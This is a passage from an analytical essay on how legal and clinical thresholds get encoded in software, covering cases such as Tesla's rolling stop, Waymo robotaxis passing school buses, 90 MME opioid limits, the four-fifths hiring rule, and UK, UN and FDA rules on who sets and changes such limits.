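The premises support a narrower permission than Tesla originally had. They can justify a small margin over the limit on a busy motorway, where the driver has recently chosen it and the car can match other traffic, but not 45 km/h on an empty street with a 30 km/h limit, which the 50% offset allowed. Tesla could encode this difference by setting the maximum offset by road type, with zero in 30 zones. A single 10% cap is simpler to inspect, but it applies equally to motorways and school streets.

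### Driving profiles in the United States

American Teslas once had a similar offset. Version 14 of the software, released in October 2025, replaced it with driving profiles named, from slowest to fastest, Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Sloth drives below the speed limit, while faster profiles can exceed it. Electrek's writer, who had liked choosing 10 km/h over the limit, found Sloth and Chill too slow and complained that presets gave the driver less control.

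These profiles needed no prior approval because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards. American critics have still challenged the system's speed, including through a petition about school zones.

A profile may be the better design for a driver who wants a relaxed or hurried trip without working out an offset, but it is harder to assess as a limit. An inspector can set an offset of 10%, drive through a 50 zone and check that the car stays at or below 55. To test "Hurry" in the same way, the inspector would first need Tesla to specify the highest speed the profile allows on that road.

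## How encoded limits have failed

An inspector who tests a 10% speed offset learns whether the car follows the limit set in its software. A car that passes can still break the law in two ways. The encoded limit may differ from the legal one, so the car breaks the law while working as its developers intended. Or the encoded limit may be correct, but the car exceeds it because a camera misreads a sign or a person overrides the check.

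The encoding is wrong if the system would still breach the limit when every fact reaching the program is correct and everyone follows its output. Telling the two kinds of failure apart matters because they need different repairs. A better camera can help a car that can't see the sign, but not one whose developers gave it the wrong threshold.

The six cases below cover both kinds of failure. Two involve only ordinary software.

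| Case | Software | Part of the limit that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's "rolling stop" | A rule acting on what learned models detect | Threshold |
| The 90-milligram opioid threshold | Ordinary | Scope, exceptions and response |
| The four-fifths guideline in hiring | Learned models | Exceptions and response |
| Waymo robotaxis and school buses | Learned models combined with rules | An exception the law doesn't contain, then the data source |
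| A hospital overdose in San Francisco | Ordinary | Data source and response |
| Tesla robotaxis in school zones (alleged) | Learned model | Not yet known |

### Stopping at 5.6 mph

At an American all-way stop, every road into the junction has a stop sign and every driver must stop completely. In October 2020 Tesla gave early users of its supervised driving system a feature called "rolling stop", which let the car go through without stopping. Tesla described the feature in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

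The feature worked only when seven conditions were met. The driver had to have switched it on, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h). The car also had to detect no relevant moving cars near the junction and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

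The law requires a complete stop, but Tesla's software let cars roll at up to 5.6 mph. That speed is 2.5 metres per second, so an engineer probably picked a round number in metric units. Tesla gave the range of rolling speeds as 0.1 to 5.6 mph, which suggests that the software counted anything slower than 0.1 mph as a stop. Sensors are imprecise, so a tolerance of about 0.1 mph is hard to avoid, but measurement error doesn't explain the rest of the range.

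Elon Musk argued that "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear (Insurance Journal, 2022). His argument appeals to the purpose of the rule, which the seven conditions follow fairly closely. But a car that detects no cyclist may have missed one. A full stop gives the sensors more time to find the cyclist, and the rolling stop gave up that time in exactly the cases where the sensors had missed someone at first.

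Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries among the 53,822 cars with the feature. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, it agreed to a recall and disabled the feature through an over-the-air software update.

The update removed the feature, but Tesla's trouble with stop signs continued. In February 2023 it recalled 362,758 cars. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) lists four behaviors that might break local traffic laws, including how long the car stopped at certain stop signs, particularly when nobody else was at the junction, and its speed in variable speed zones, which depended partly on the driver's speed offset. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall.

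The 2023 complaint concerns a different part of the encoding. In temporal logic, the plain version of the rule is:

always (the car enters the junction → at some point since it reached the sign, speed = 0)

A car whose speed is zero for a tenth of a second satisfies this condition. American traffic codes generally require a complete stop without giving a minimum duration, so a developer who wants to require a longer stop has to choose the duration.

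Engineers almost certainly wrote the seven conditions by hand, with learned models supplying the facts about cars and pedestrians. According to InsideEVs, version 11 of Tesla's software had over 300,000 lines of explicit control code, and version 12 replaced nearly all of it with a network that learned from human driving. At a demonstration of version 12, the car slowed at a stop sign without halting and drove over the painted line. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had trained the system specially to obey them because regulators insisted.

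Tesla has since told European authorities that good handling of traffic rules is one of the "natural emergent properties" of imitating human drivers. If Elluswamy's figure is right, stop signs are a clear counterexample, because drivers came to a full stop in only about five of every 1,000 recorded approaches. Deleting the written feature therefore couldn't prevent the later system from learning the same habit from its data.

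It is unclear how well the special training worked. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* relays October 2025 reports of Teslas failing to stop at stop signs. A camera that can read such signs may still miss one, and a network can reproduce a common habit without anyone having chosen it. The cameras' ability to read the signs therefore doesn't establish Jalopnik's inference that the software was "deliberately choosing to break the law".

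That month NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas over traffic violations. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025).

### A caution about opioids that became a ceiling

Tesla loosened a rule. With opioid painkillers, insurers and others did the opposite and turned flexible advice into a strict rule.

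Opioids differ in strength, so doctors convert doses into morphine milligram equivalents (MME). One milligram of oxycodone counts as 1.5 milligrams of morphine, so 60 mg of oxycodone a day is 90 MME. In its 2016 *Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Chronic Pain*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised clinicians to avoid raising a dose to 90 MME a day or more, or to "carefully justify" doing so. The advice was voluntary and was written for primary care doctors treating adults with chronic pain outside cancer treatment, palliative care and end-of-life care.

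Insurers, pharmacies and state programmes wanted a rule that a computer could apply to every prescription. They use ordinary software, which multiplies the dose in each of a patient's opioid prescriptions by a conversion factor, adds the results and compares the total with a fixed limit.

| Part | The CDC's advice | A typical fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | The dose a clinician is considering raising the patient to | The patient's current total dose |
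| Threshold | 90 MME a day | 90 MME a day |
| Scope | Adults with chronic pain in primary care | Often nearly everyone with an opioid prescription |
| Exceptions | Any case the clinician can justify | Cases the insurer approves in advance |
| Response | Think again, and give reasons | Refuse to pay or dispense |

Only the guideline's threshold carried over unchanged into the fixed limits, which is probably why they looked faithful to it. The CDC's sentence about 90 MME doesn't apply to a patient who has taken 120 MME a day for years, because nobody is proposing an increase. But under the fixed limit, the pharmacy's computer rejects that patient's next refill, and the doctor has to get an exemption, cut the dose by more than a quarter or stop the drug.

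The way doses were measured also changed. The CDC counted a milligram of hydromorphone as 4 MME in 2016 and as 5 in 2022, so a patient on 20 mg a day went from 80 MME to 100 without taking any more of the drug.

In early 2018 the administrators of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, proposed a hard limit at 90 MME. After doctors and patients objected, they settled on an alert that a pharmacist could clear after speaking to the prescriber, and let insurers add a hard limit at 200 MME or above. Walmart's pharmacies limited first prescriptions for acute pain to seven days and 50 MME, the guideline's lower threshold, although the CDC had written that threshold for chronic pain. Human Rights Watch interviewed patients and doctors for *Not Allowed to Be Compassionate* (2018) and found doctors cutting doses against their own judgement because they feared regulators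 or insurers.

Several studies found that patients fared badly after such reductions. Mark and Parish (2019), in *Opioid medication discontinuation and risk of adverse opioid-related health care events*, followed 494 Medicaid patients in Vermont who came off high doses. Half of them went from a high dose to none in a day or less, and 49% later had an opioid-related hospital stay or emergency visit. Oliva, Bowe and colleagues (2020) studied nearly 1.4 million veterans in *Associations between stopping prescriptions for opioids, length of opioid treatment, and overdose or suicide deaths in US veterans*. Among veterans who had taken opioids for more than 400 days, those who stopped died of overdose or suicide at almost seven times the rate of those who continued.

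Slower reductions also carried risks. *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioids* (Agnoli, Xing and colleagues, 2021) covers 113,618 patients on stable doses of at least 50 MME. After a reduction, patients had 9.3 emergency visits or hospital stays for overdose or withdrawal per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 among patients whose doses stayed the same. The rates for mental health crises were 7.6 and 3.3.

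These studies can't show how many people the 90 MME limits harmed. Doctors often cut a dose because they have noticed signs of addiction or depression, which raise the risk of overdose and suicide anyway. Some of the data also predate the guideline. *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* (Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues, 2022) was designed to imitate a randomised trial and left out patients with signs of opioid misuse. It found a much smaller difference: about 1.1% of patients whose doses fell had an overdose or suicide event, compared with just under 1.0% of those on stable doses. Forced reductions probably do increase the risk, but the sevenfold figure isn't a reliable estimate of how much.

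The CDC responded in April 2019 by publicly warning against "misapplication" of the guideline. It objected to hard limits and abrupt reductions, and said its advice on 90 MME did not address patients already above that dose. An article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by the guideline's lead writers made the same case. In November 2022 the CDC published a new guideline that removed the 90 MME figure from its recommendations and stated that none of them should serve as an absolute limit for policy or practice.

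The revision did not change the rules that insurers, states and pharmacy chains had based on the earlier guideline, so each had to change its own. Some kept the old number, and Medicare kept its alert at 90 MME. Someone who encodes a guideline can reduce this problem by recording which version each number came from and checking for revisions, as software teams do with the code libraries they depend on. Even so, deleting a limit takes more courage than updating it, and the 2022 text gave these institutions no new number to replace 90.

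### The four-fifths guideline in hiring software

American hiring law provides another example of a numerical threshold being used without its qualifications. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer can be liable for "disparate impact" if a hiring method disproportionately screens out one group, even unintentionally. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which include a rule of thumb for spotting such cases. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies will generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact.

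Suppose a screening model passes 200 of 400 men (50%) and 38 of 100 women (38%). The ratio is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76, which is below 0.8. Computer scientists turned this calculation into a constraint that a developer can build into a model's training or test before release:

selection rate of each group ≥ 0.8 × highest selection rate

The agencies used the ratio as a reason to look closer. They added that a ratio above 0.8 may still count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, and that a ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small.

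| Applicants | Men passed | Women passed | Ratio | Constraint | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 men, 10 women | 5 (50%) | 3 (30%) | 0.60 | Fails | Easily |
| 400 men, 100 women | 200 (50%) | 38 (38%) | 0.76 | Fails | Unlikely |
| 20,000 men, 20,000 women | 10,000 (50%) | 8,200 (41%) | 0.82 | Passes | No |

The constraint rejects the model in the first row, where changing two decisions would have closed the gap. It accepts the model in the third row, where 1,800 fewer women than men got through.

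Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, accuse computer scientists of "epistemic trespassing", meaning passing judgement in a field outside their expertise. A disparate-impact case has three stages. The applicant shows that the method has an adverse impact, the employer may reply that it is job-related and necessary for the business, and the applicant may still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. The four-fifths calculation is one piece of evidence at the first stage. A model with a ratio of 0.7 can be lawful if it measures something the job needs, and one with a ratio of 0.85 can be unlawful. Watkins and colleagues also object that developers put the rule into general fairness toolkits and apply it outside American employment, where it has no legal standing.

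Developers chose the four-fifths rule for understandable reasons. A company that sells hiring software can calculate selection rates before release, but whether a test is job-related depends on the job and the employer's evidence. If the ratio between groups' rates stays above 0.8, the customer is also less likely to have to defend the software. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2020), Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues found that several vendors appealed to the rule. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues audited one of them, pymetrics, and confirmed that it tested its learned models against the rule before using them.

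The constraint can help as a minimum requirement, because a developer who discovers a ratio of 0.5 may then find a test that predicts performance equally well with a smaller gap. But an optimiser can also satisfy the constraint in ways that help nobody. In the example with 400 men, rejecting ten of the men who passed brings the ratio to exactly 0.8, just as passing two more women does. If the developer reaches 0.8 by giving men and women different pass marks, the employer breaks another part of Title VII, which has banned that practice since 1991.

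Developers also have to choose which stage to measure. Suppose an employer screens CVs, then uses an online test, then a video interview. Each stage has a ratio of 0.85, so all three pass, but the ratio across the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.61.

The harm is hard to count because a rejected applicant rarely learns what ratio a model produced, let alone whether a better constraint would have changed the decision. The main attempt to correct the problem came in May 2023, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), one of the agencies that issued the guideline, told employers that meeting the four-fifths rule might not be enough to show that their software was lawful. The EEOC removed that advice from its website in January 2025.

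Federal agencies then cut back enforcement. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close its pending ones. A developer who trains a model to meet a ratio of 0.8 in 2026 is therefore using a test that the agencies behind it have little interest in applying. But an executive order can't repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue over disparate impact whatever the agencies do with the 1978 text. New York City took a different approach in 2023. It requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish selection-rate ratios every year, but it does not set a minimum ratio.

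### Robotaxis and school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, and nearby drivers must stop and stay stopped. According to NHTSA, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus in September 2025 but then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

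Waymo's cars could recognize when to stop for a school bus, but Waymo had also programmed them not to block priority vehicles, including buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path.

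This case involved both kinds of failure. The software got the facts wrong when it predicted that the bus driver wanted to move. But the car could act on that prediction only because the software ranked "don't block the bus" above "stay stopped for the bus". Texas law contains no such exception, so the encoding was wrong too. The ranking apparently did no harm while the predictions were accurate, and the update exposed the problem. Waymo relies heavily on learned models for prediction, although it didn't specify in its report whether the change involved one.

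In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove past it. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November they updated every affected car so that it no longer prioritized moving out of the way over staying stopped. In December Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles that it had already repaired. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

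Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on its buses and kept its own count of violations by Waymo cars. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's letter of 20 November, lists 19 since the start of the school year. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, since Waymo didn't finish updating them until 17 November.

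The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road for about four hours each school morning and afternoon. Waymo refused, saying it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January.

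One of the January cases had a quite different cause, a wrong answer from a remote human assistant. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the incident from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, a bus stopped on an undivided street in Austin with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to the assistant, who was in Michigan. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

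Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. The Waymo did better than any of them until a person gave it false information. The November repair couldn't have prevented this, because the car didn't pass the bus to get out of its way. The car couldn't determine whether the limit applied, which is the "unknown" result that every encoding has to provide for. It sensibly waited and asked, but it shouldn't have proceeded on one wrong answer while the stop arms were still out.

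Waymo could instead require the human's answer and the car's own cameras to agree before the car moves. A car would then sometimes wait behind a broken-down bus whose lights were stuck on, and remote assistants presumably exist partly to resolve such situations. But a wrong "No" should count for more than a needless wait of a few minutes, because it can kill a child. NHTSA had already asked Waymo, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025), for the criteria by which the car or a remote assistant decides that the car may proceed.

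On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles and will assess whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This doesn't prove that the repair failed, because the period after the update was also much longer than the period before it. If the faulty software caused two incidents a week for nine weeks, there would be 18 incidents before the repair. If the repair then cut the rate by three-quarters, to one every two weeks, another 38 weeks of school would produce 19 more, so most of the incidents would have happened after the repair even though it largely worked.

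Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures, because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. The total also depends on how an incident is defined. NHTSA's December request covers any pass while the stop arm is out, and passes while a bus is only preparing to load, so its count may include incidents that nobody would ticket.

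Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If that is right, the November update was not enough by itself, but later changes may have been. Citations are an imperfect measure, since somebody has to record a violation and pursue it. None of the reported incidents near buses injured a child. (In a separate case in January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and Education Week (2026) reports minor injuries.)

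*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles at the end of November for two further faults. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. The second fault resembles the one with school buses, since the car again stopped correctly and then left too early. A test that checks only whether the car stops would pass in both cases. The condition has to require that the car stay stopped until the bus withdraws its arm or the officer waves it on.

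### An overdose that two alerts didn't prevent

A check can also fail even when it has the right limit and the right facts. In 2013, a 16-year-old with a rare immune disease was a patient at a University of California hospital in San Francisco. He normally took one tablet of a common antibiotic twice a day. Each tablet contained 160 mg of the ingredient that doctors use to calculate the dose. One night the hospital gave him 38½ tablets at once. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the same university, reconstructed the events in *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

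The patient weighed 38.6 kg, and hospital policy required doctors to order by body weight for anyone under 40 kg. His doctor ordered 5 mg per kilogram, which came to 193 mg. No tablet contains 193 mg, so a pharmacist asked the doctor to re-enter the order as 160 mg. The doctor typed 160, but the box next to the number was still set to mg per kilogram:

160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg, or about 38½ tablets

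The prescribing system, which was ordinary software, showed overdose alerts to the doctor and then the pharmacist, and both dismissed them. A robot then packaged the tablets. The nurse thought the number of tablets was strange, but when she scanned the barcodes, the system confirmed that they matched the order. The barcode check only compares the drug with the order, so it can't detect an error in the order itself. The patient had a seizure and stopped breathing for a time, but he recovered.

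The first failure was in the data source, where a wrong unit turned a normal dose into an enormous one. The limit caught the error, but the response to the alert failed. According to Wachter, pharmacists at the hospital saw alerts on nearly half of about 350,000 medication orders a month, and the alert for a dose 38 times too high looked much like an alert for one slightly over the maximum. Clinicians elsewhere also override most of the alerts they see. Someone who dismisses hundreds of false alarms a week is unlikely to read each new alert carefully.

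Wachter reports that the hospital had decided against hard limits, meaning maximum doses that staff couldn't exceed, partly because it treats many patients with rare diseases or on research protocols, who sometimes need unusual doses. This is a fair objection to a hard limit at the usual maximum, but a much weaker one to a limit set far higher. Hardly any patient needs ten times the usual maximum of an antibiotic, so the hospital could have kept a soft limit at the maximum and added a hard one at ten times that dose, which would have blocked this order.

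Afterwards the hospital began to remove unhelpful alerts, which is slow because somebody has to decide about each one. One hospital can't easily tell whether this has made such overdoses less likely, because they were already rare. Fewer alerts should make the remaining ones more noticeable, but a soft limit still works only if a person, who may be tired, reads the alert.

### School zones

The newest case is still an allegation. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. These cars use a learned model and run without a supervising driver. On 9 October, NHTSA opened a file to decide whether to grant the petition. Granting it would lead to a full investigation. The file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and lists four reports, with no crashes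 or injuries. Three are social media reports that came with the petition, and the fourth may be the petition itself.

If the videos are genuine, they could show either kind of failure. The lower speed limit in an American school zone usually applies only at certain hours or while a beacon is flashing. A car that reads the sign correctly but misses the flashing beacon will apply the ordinary limit, which would be an error about the facts. A car that detects the active zone but still drives a few mph over the limit, because its developers allowed a margin to keep up with traffic, would have the wrong threshold.

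Video taken from outside a Tesla speeding past a school can't show whether the car detected the wrong limit or set its maximum speed above the limit it detected. To tell which happened, NHTSA would need the car's log of the limit it detected at that moment and the maximum speed it set.

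## Who has the authority to set the threshold

Suppose an engineer lets a robotaxi exceed the speed limit by 3 mph, and it passes a school at 28 mph in a 25 mph zone. The car is speeding, because the engineer's margin didn't change the legal limit. But the engineer's choice of margin affected the car's speed more than the authority's choice of limit did.

Arguments about who may "set the threshold" often mix up four powers:

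- setting the limit, by making 25 mph the legal maximum;
- interpreting it, for example by deciding whether half a second at 26 mph on a downhill stretch is a breach;
- choosing the number in the software, by programming the car to stay at or below 28 mph;
- changing that number later, with an update that raises it to 30 or lowers it to 25.

| Power | Driving | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Set the limit | Legislature, for general limits; road authority, for particular roads | Drug regulator, for the label; guideline body, for recommendations |
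| Interpret it | Type-approval authority, before sale; driver, on the road; courts, in a dispute | Clinician, for each patient; courts, after harm |
| Choose the number in the software | Manufacturer, within what the approval authority accepts; driver, where the car offers a speed offset | Hospital pharmacy committee, for drug libraries; vendor, for limits built into a product |
| Change it later | Manufacturer, by software update, sometimes with fresh approval; driver, through the settings | Pharmacy committee or vendor, sometimes with a regulator's approval |

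Different people may have the authority to write a threshold, remove it from software, and interpret it for a patient. The CDC wrote the 90-milligram opioid threshold but couldn't remove it from the software of insurers and pharmacies. Doctors could still interpret the guideline for each patient, but this helped little once a pharmacy's computer had rejected the prescription.

In driver assistance, the division of authority depends partly on who starts a manoeuvre. Under the UN rules for such systems, published on EUR-Lex, manufacturers must design a system to follow national traffic rules when it starts a manoeuvre. When the driver starts one, the system only assists and doesn't ensure compliance. The driver remains responsible in both cases, and so may have to answer for the manufacturer's interpretation of the law.

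### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has tried to set in law who judges whether a self-driving car is good enough. According to Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), a 2018 Act let the transport secretary list vehicles as automated at their own discretion, though none has been listed. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 limits that discretion by requiring that a vehicle be designed to drive itself and be able to do so "safely and legally".

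The Act defines "legally" and "safely" loosely. A vehicle travels legally if it has an "acceptably low" risk of committing a traffic infraction, and safely if it travels to an "acceptably safe" standard. Parliament evidently didn't expect perfect compliance, but it didn't specify how many infractions would be too many. In Kaplow's terms, it wrote a standard and left others to decide most of what it requires.

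Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the transport secretary much of the job of setting the safety threshold for self-driving vehicles. The secretary must write a Statement of Safety Principles and have particular regard to it when deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough. Under the Act, the statement must aim to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes Britain's roads safer overall. The secretary must consult industry, road users and safety groups, and Parliament can reject the statement.

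In June 2026, the government published ten draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The first is that vehicles should follow traffic laws, including speed limits, and the Highway Code. Others cover hazards, weather, vulnerable road users and the emergency services. The tenth matters most for learned policies. If a company uses data from human drivers to show that its vehicle is safe, those drivers should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are sober and attentive and who "follow traffic rules". A company therefore couldn't defend a rolling stop on the grounds that nearly all drivers do the same.

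A careful and competent driver is better than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The phrase "careful and competent" is otherwise hard to define. The Law Commissions, which review the law in Britain, consulted on three possible benchmarks for automated vehicles: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and a driver who is safer than average. Respondents disagreed, so the commissions recommended that the transport secretary publish a safety standard. In a later government consultation, 56% supported "competent and careful" and 39% opposed it. Members of the public in workshops often found the phrase ambiguous.

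The Act allows a higher standard than careful and competent, but the draft doesn't set one. The Department for Transport argues that nobody has defined a higher standard and that going beyond international rules would delay vehicles that could save lives. Some respondents thought the benchmark unambitious for machines that don't get tired or distracted.

The draft also contains no numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department's main reason is that early fleets will be too small to prove they have met one. A calculation for deaths supports this. Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles, so a fleet would have to cover roughly 600 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is lower. That is more than ten times the distance covered in the American study of Waymo's robotaxis that the department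 cites.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to traffic infractions, because they are much more common. If a car drives 3,000 miles without one, we can conclude with the same confidence that its rate on such roads is below one per 1,000 miles. The government could therefore put a number on "acceptably low", but it would first have to decide how to count infractions, which the 52 student programmers disagreed about.

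The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The government expects the full framework to be ready by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026). Once vehicles are on the road, the transport secretary must publish a yearly report on how well they meet the principles. The Act also moves much of the legal responsibility for how a car drives from the person inside it to the company behind the system.

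### The UN regulation

A draft UN regulation on automated driving uses almost the same benchmark, a "competent and careful" human driver. The draft requires vehicles to comply with traffic law, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe, and a type-approval authority reviews it. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads (UN News, 2026).

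The regulation relies more on the safety case, the company's safety management and later monitoring than on tests with a pass mark, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A parallel UN text, meant partly for countries such as the United States that don't use type approval, takes the same approach. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft of this parallel text sets no quantitative performance requirements. The draft requires, for example, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision".

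Manufacturers have a large share of the power to interpret the "competent and careful driver" benchmark. Under proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they would explain how they determine what such a driver would do, and no method would count as better than another. One company might use crash statistics and another a model of human reaction times. The approval authority can reject a poor explanation.

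Authorities can also define the driver. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch authority RDW is considering defining the driver as someone who drives well enough to enter training as a driving examiner, according to the Department for Transport. A research institute under China's Ministry of Public Security has gone further and developed 398 criteria for testing whether automated cars follow traffic rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025). China is using the method in a pilot project. With so many criteria, a public body makes choices that the UN approach leaves mostly to companies, and it has to update the criteria when the law or the technology changes.

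The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets approval rules for some fully driverless vehicles. As first published, it treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of "a manually driven vehicle" in comparable situations. This may be a lower standard than the British one. Suppose ordinary drivers in a city injure ten people per 100 million km and careful, competent drivers injure six. A robotaxi fleet that injures eight would meet the EU standard but not the British one. Member states also keep the right to regulate how driverless vehicles operate in traffic, so EU approval doesn't give a manufacturer any power over local limits.

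The UN's vehicle forum adopted the regulation in June 2026, but it isn't yet in force. Under the formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries in the underlying treaty have six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after adoption. The guidance on how to apply it was still a draft in the summer (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026).

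### Publishing limits as data

A carmaker has less to interpret if the authority that sets a speed limit also publishes it in a format software can read. In England, councils set many local limits through traffic regulation orders, legal documents that describe each stretch of road in words or on a map. The Department for Transport has developed a common format for digital versions, and the 2024 Act lets the transport secretary require authorities to supply the data. In the EU, a 2023 directive on intelligent transport systems requires member states to make digital speed-limit data available, starting with major roads. Manas and colleagues mention that the US Federal Highway Administration began work in 2021 on a prototype database of traffic regulations for automated vehicles.

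These projects move the encoding of each limit's number, place and hours from the carmaker to a public body, but the carmaker still has to choose a tolerance and decide how the car should respond to fog. A database of orders will also omit limits that come from general law. In England, a road with street lamps no more than about 183 metres apart normally has a 30 mph limit without any order, so a complete map of limits needs to include lamp posts.

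Official data will sometimes disagree with the roadside sign, and which one prevails depends on how the country sets its limits. In Germany, authorities may normally regulate traffic only through signs, signals and similar devices. The sign is itself the legal order, so a database entry can't override it, and drivers generally have to obey it even if the authority shouldn't have put it up.

Under English law, the order creates the speed limit, but on a road without street lighting, a court can't convict a driver of exceeding a limit that no sign indicates. Suppose a council lowers the limit on such a road from 50 to 30 mph on 1 March, but workers don't change the signs until 4 March. On 2 March the database gives 30, but a court couldn't convict someone driving at 45 of breaking the new limit. If the order and the signs both specify 30 but a clerk types 50 into the database, a car that relies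 on the database and travels at 45 is speeding.

Under both systems, a car that can read the sign reliably should normally follow it, use the data as a check, and report any disagreement to the road authority. A legislature could make the data binding on automated cars, but human drivers would still have to follow the signs. In the example above, automated cars would then have a limit of 30, while everyone else would in effect have a limit of 50.

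Even without that change, people can give an official database more authority than the law does. In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, a chapter of the COHUBICOL study of computational law, Diver describes the same risk with benefits calculators, whose results people may treat as legally accurate even when they are wrong. If every carmaker uses the same database, a wrong entry will affect every automated car. Diver also quotes a proposal that encoded law should be traceable to the legislation and add no assumptions. Each entry in a speed-limit database could identify the order that set the limit, so that anyone could compare the two.

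### Agreeing on changes in advance

Whoever sets a threshold has little control over it if the manufacturer can change it soon afterward. US law normally requires a medical device manufacturer to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the FDA has also been able to approve a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

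Under FDA guidance finalized in December 2024, a manufacturer's plan for changing an AI device should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. The changes generally have to stay within the device's approved purpose.

Suppose a device warns nurses when a learned model puts a patient's risk of dangerously low blood pressure above 30%. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model and move the threshold anywhere between 25% and 35%, as long as the new version still catches at least 90% of cases in a fixed set of test records. The manufacturer can't release a version under the plan if it catches only 88%, even if it halves the number of false alarms. The manufacturer needs a new application to set the threshold at 40%, or to release a version for children when the FDA approved the device only for adults.

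The wording of the test matters as much as the permitted range. If the plan allows the share of cases detected to fall by up to one percentage point with each update, a device that starts at 95% could drop to 90% after five updates that each passed. A fixed minimum, or a comparison with the version the FDA originally approved, prevents this. Manufacturers that follow the guidance consider the combined effect of their planned changes, which should help expose this decline.

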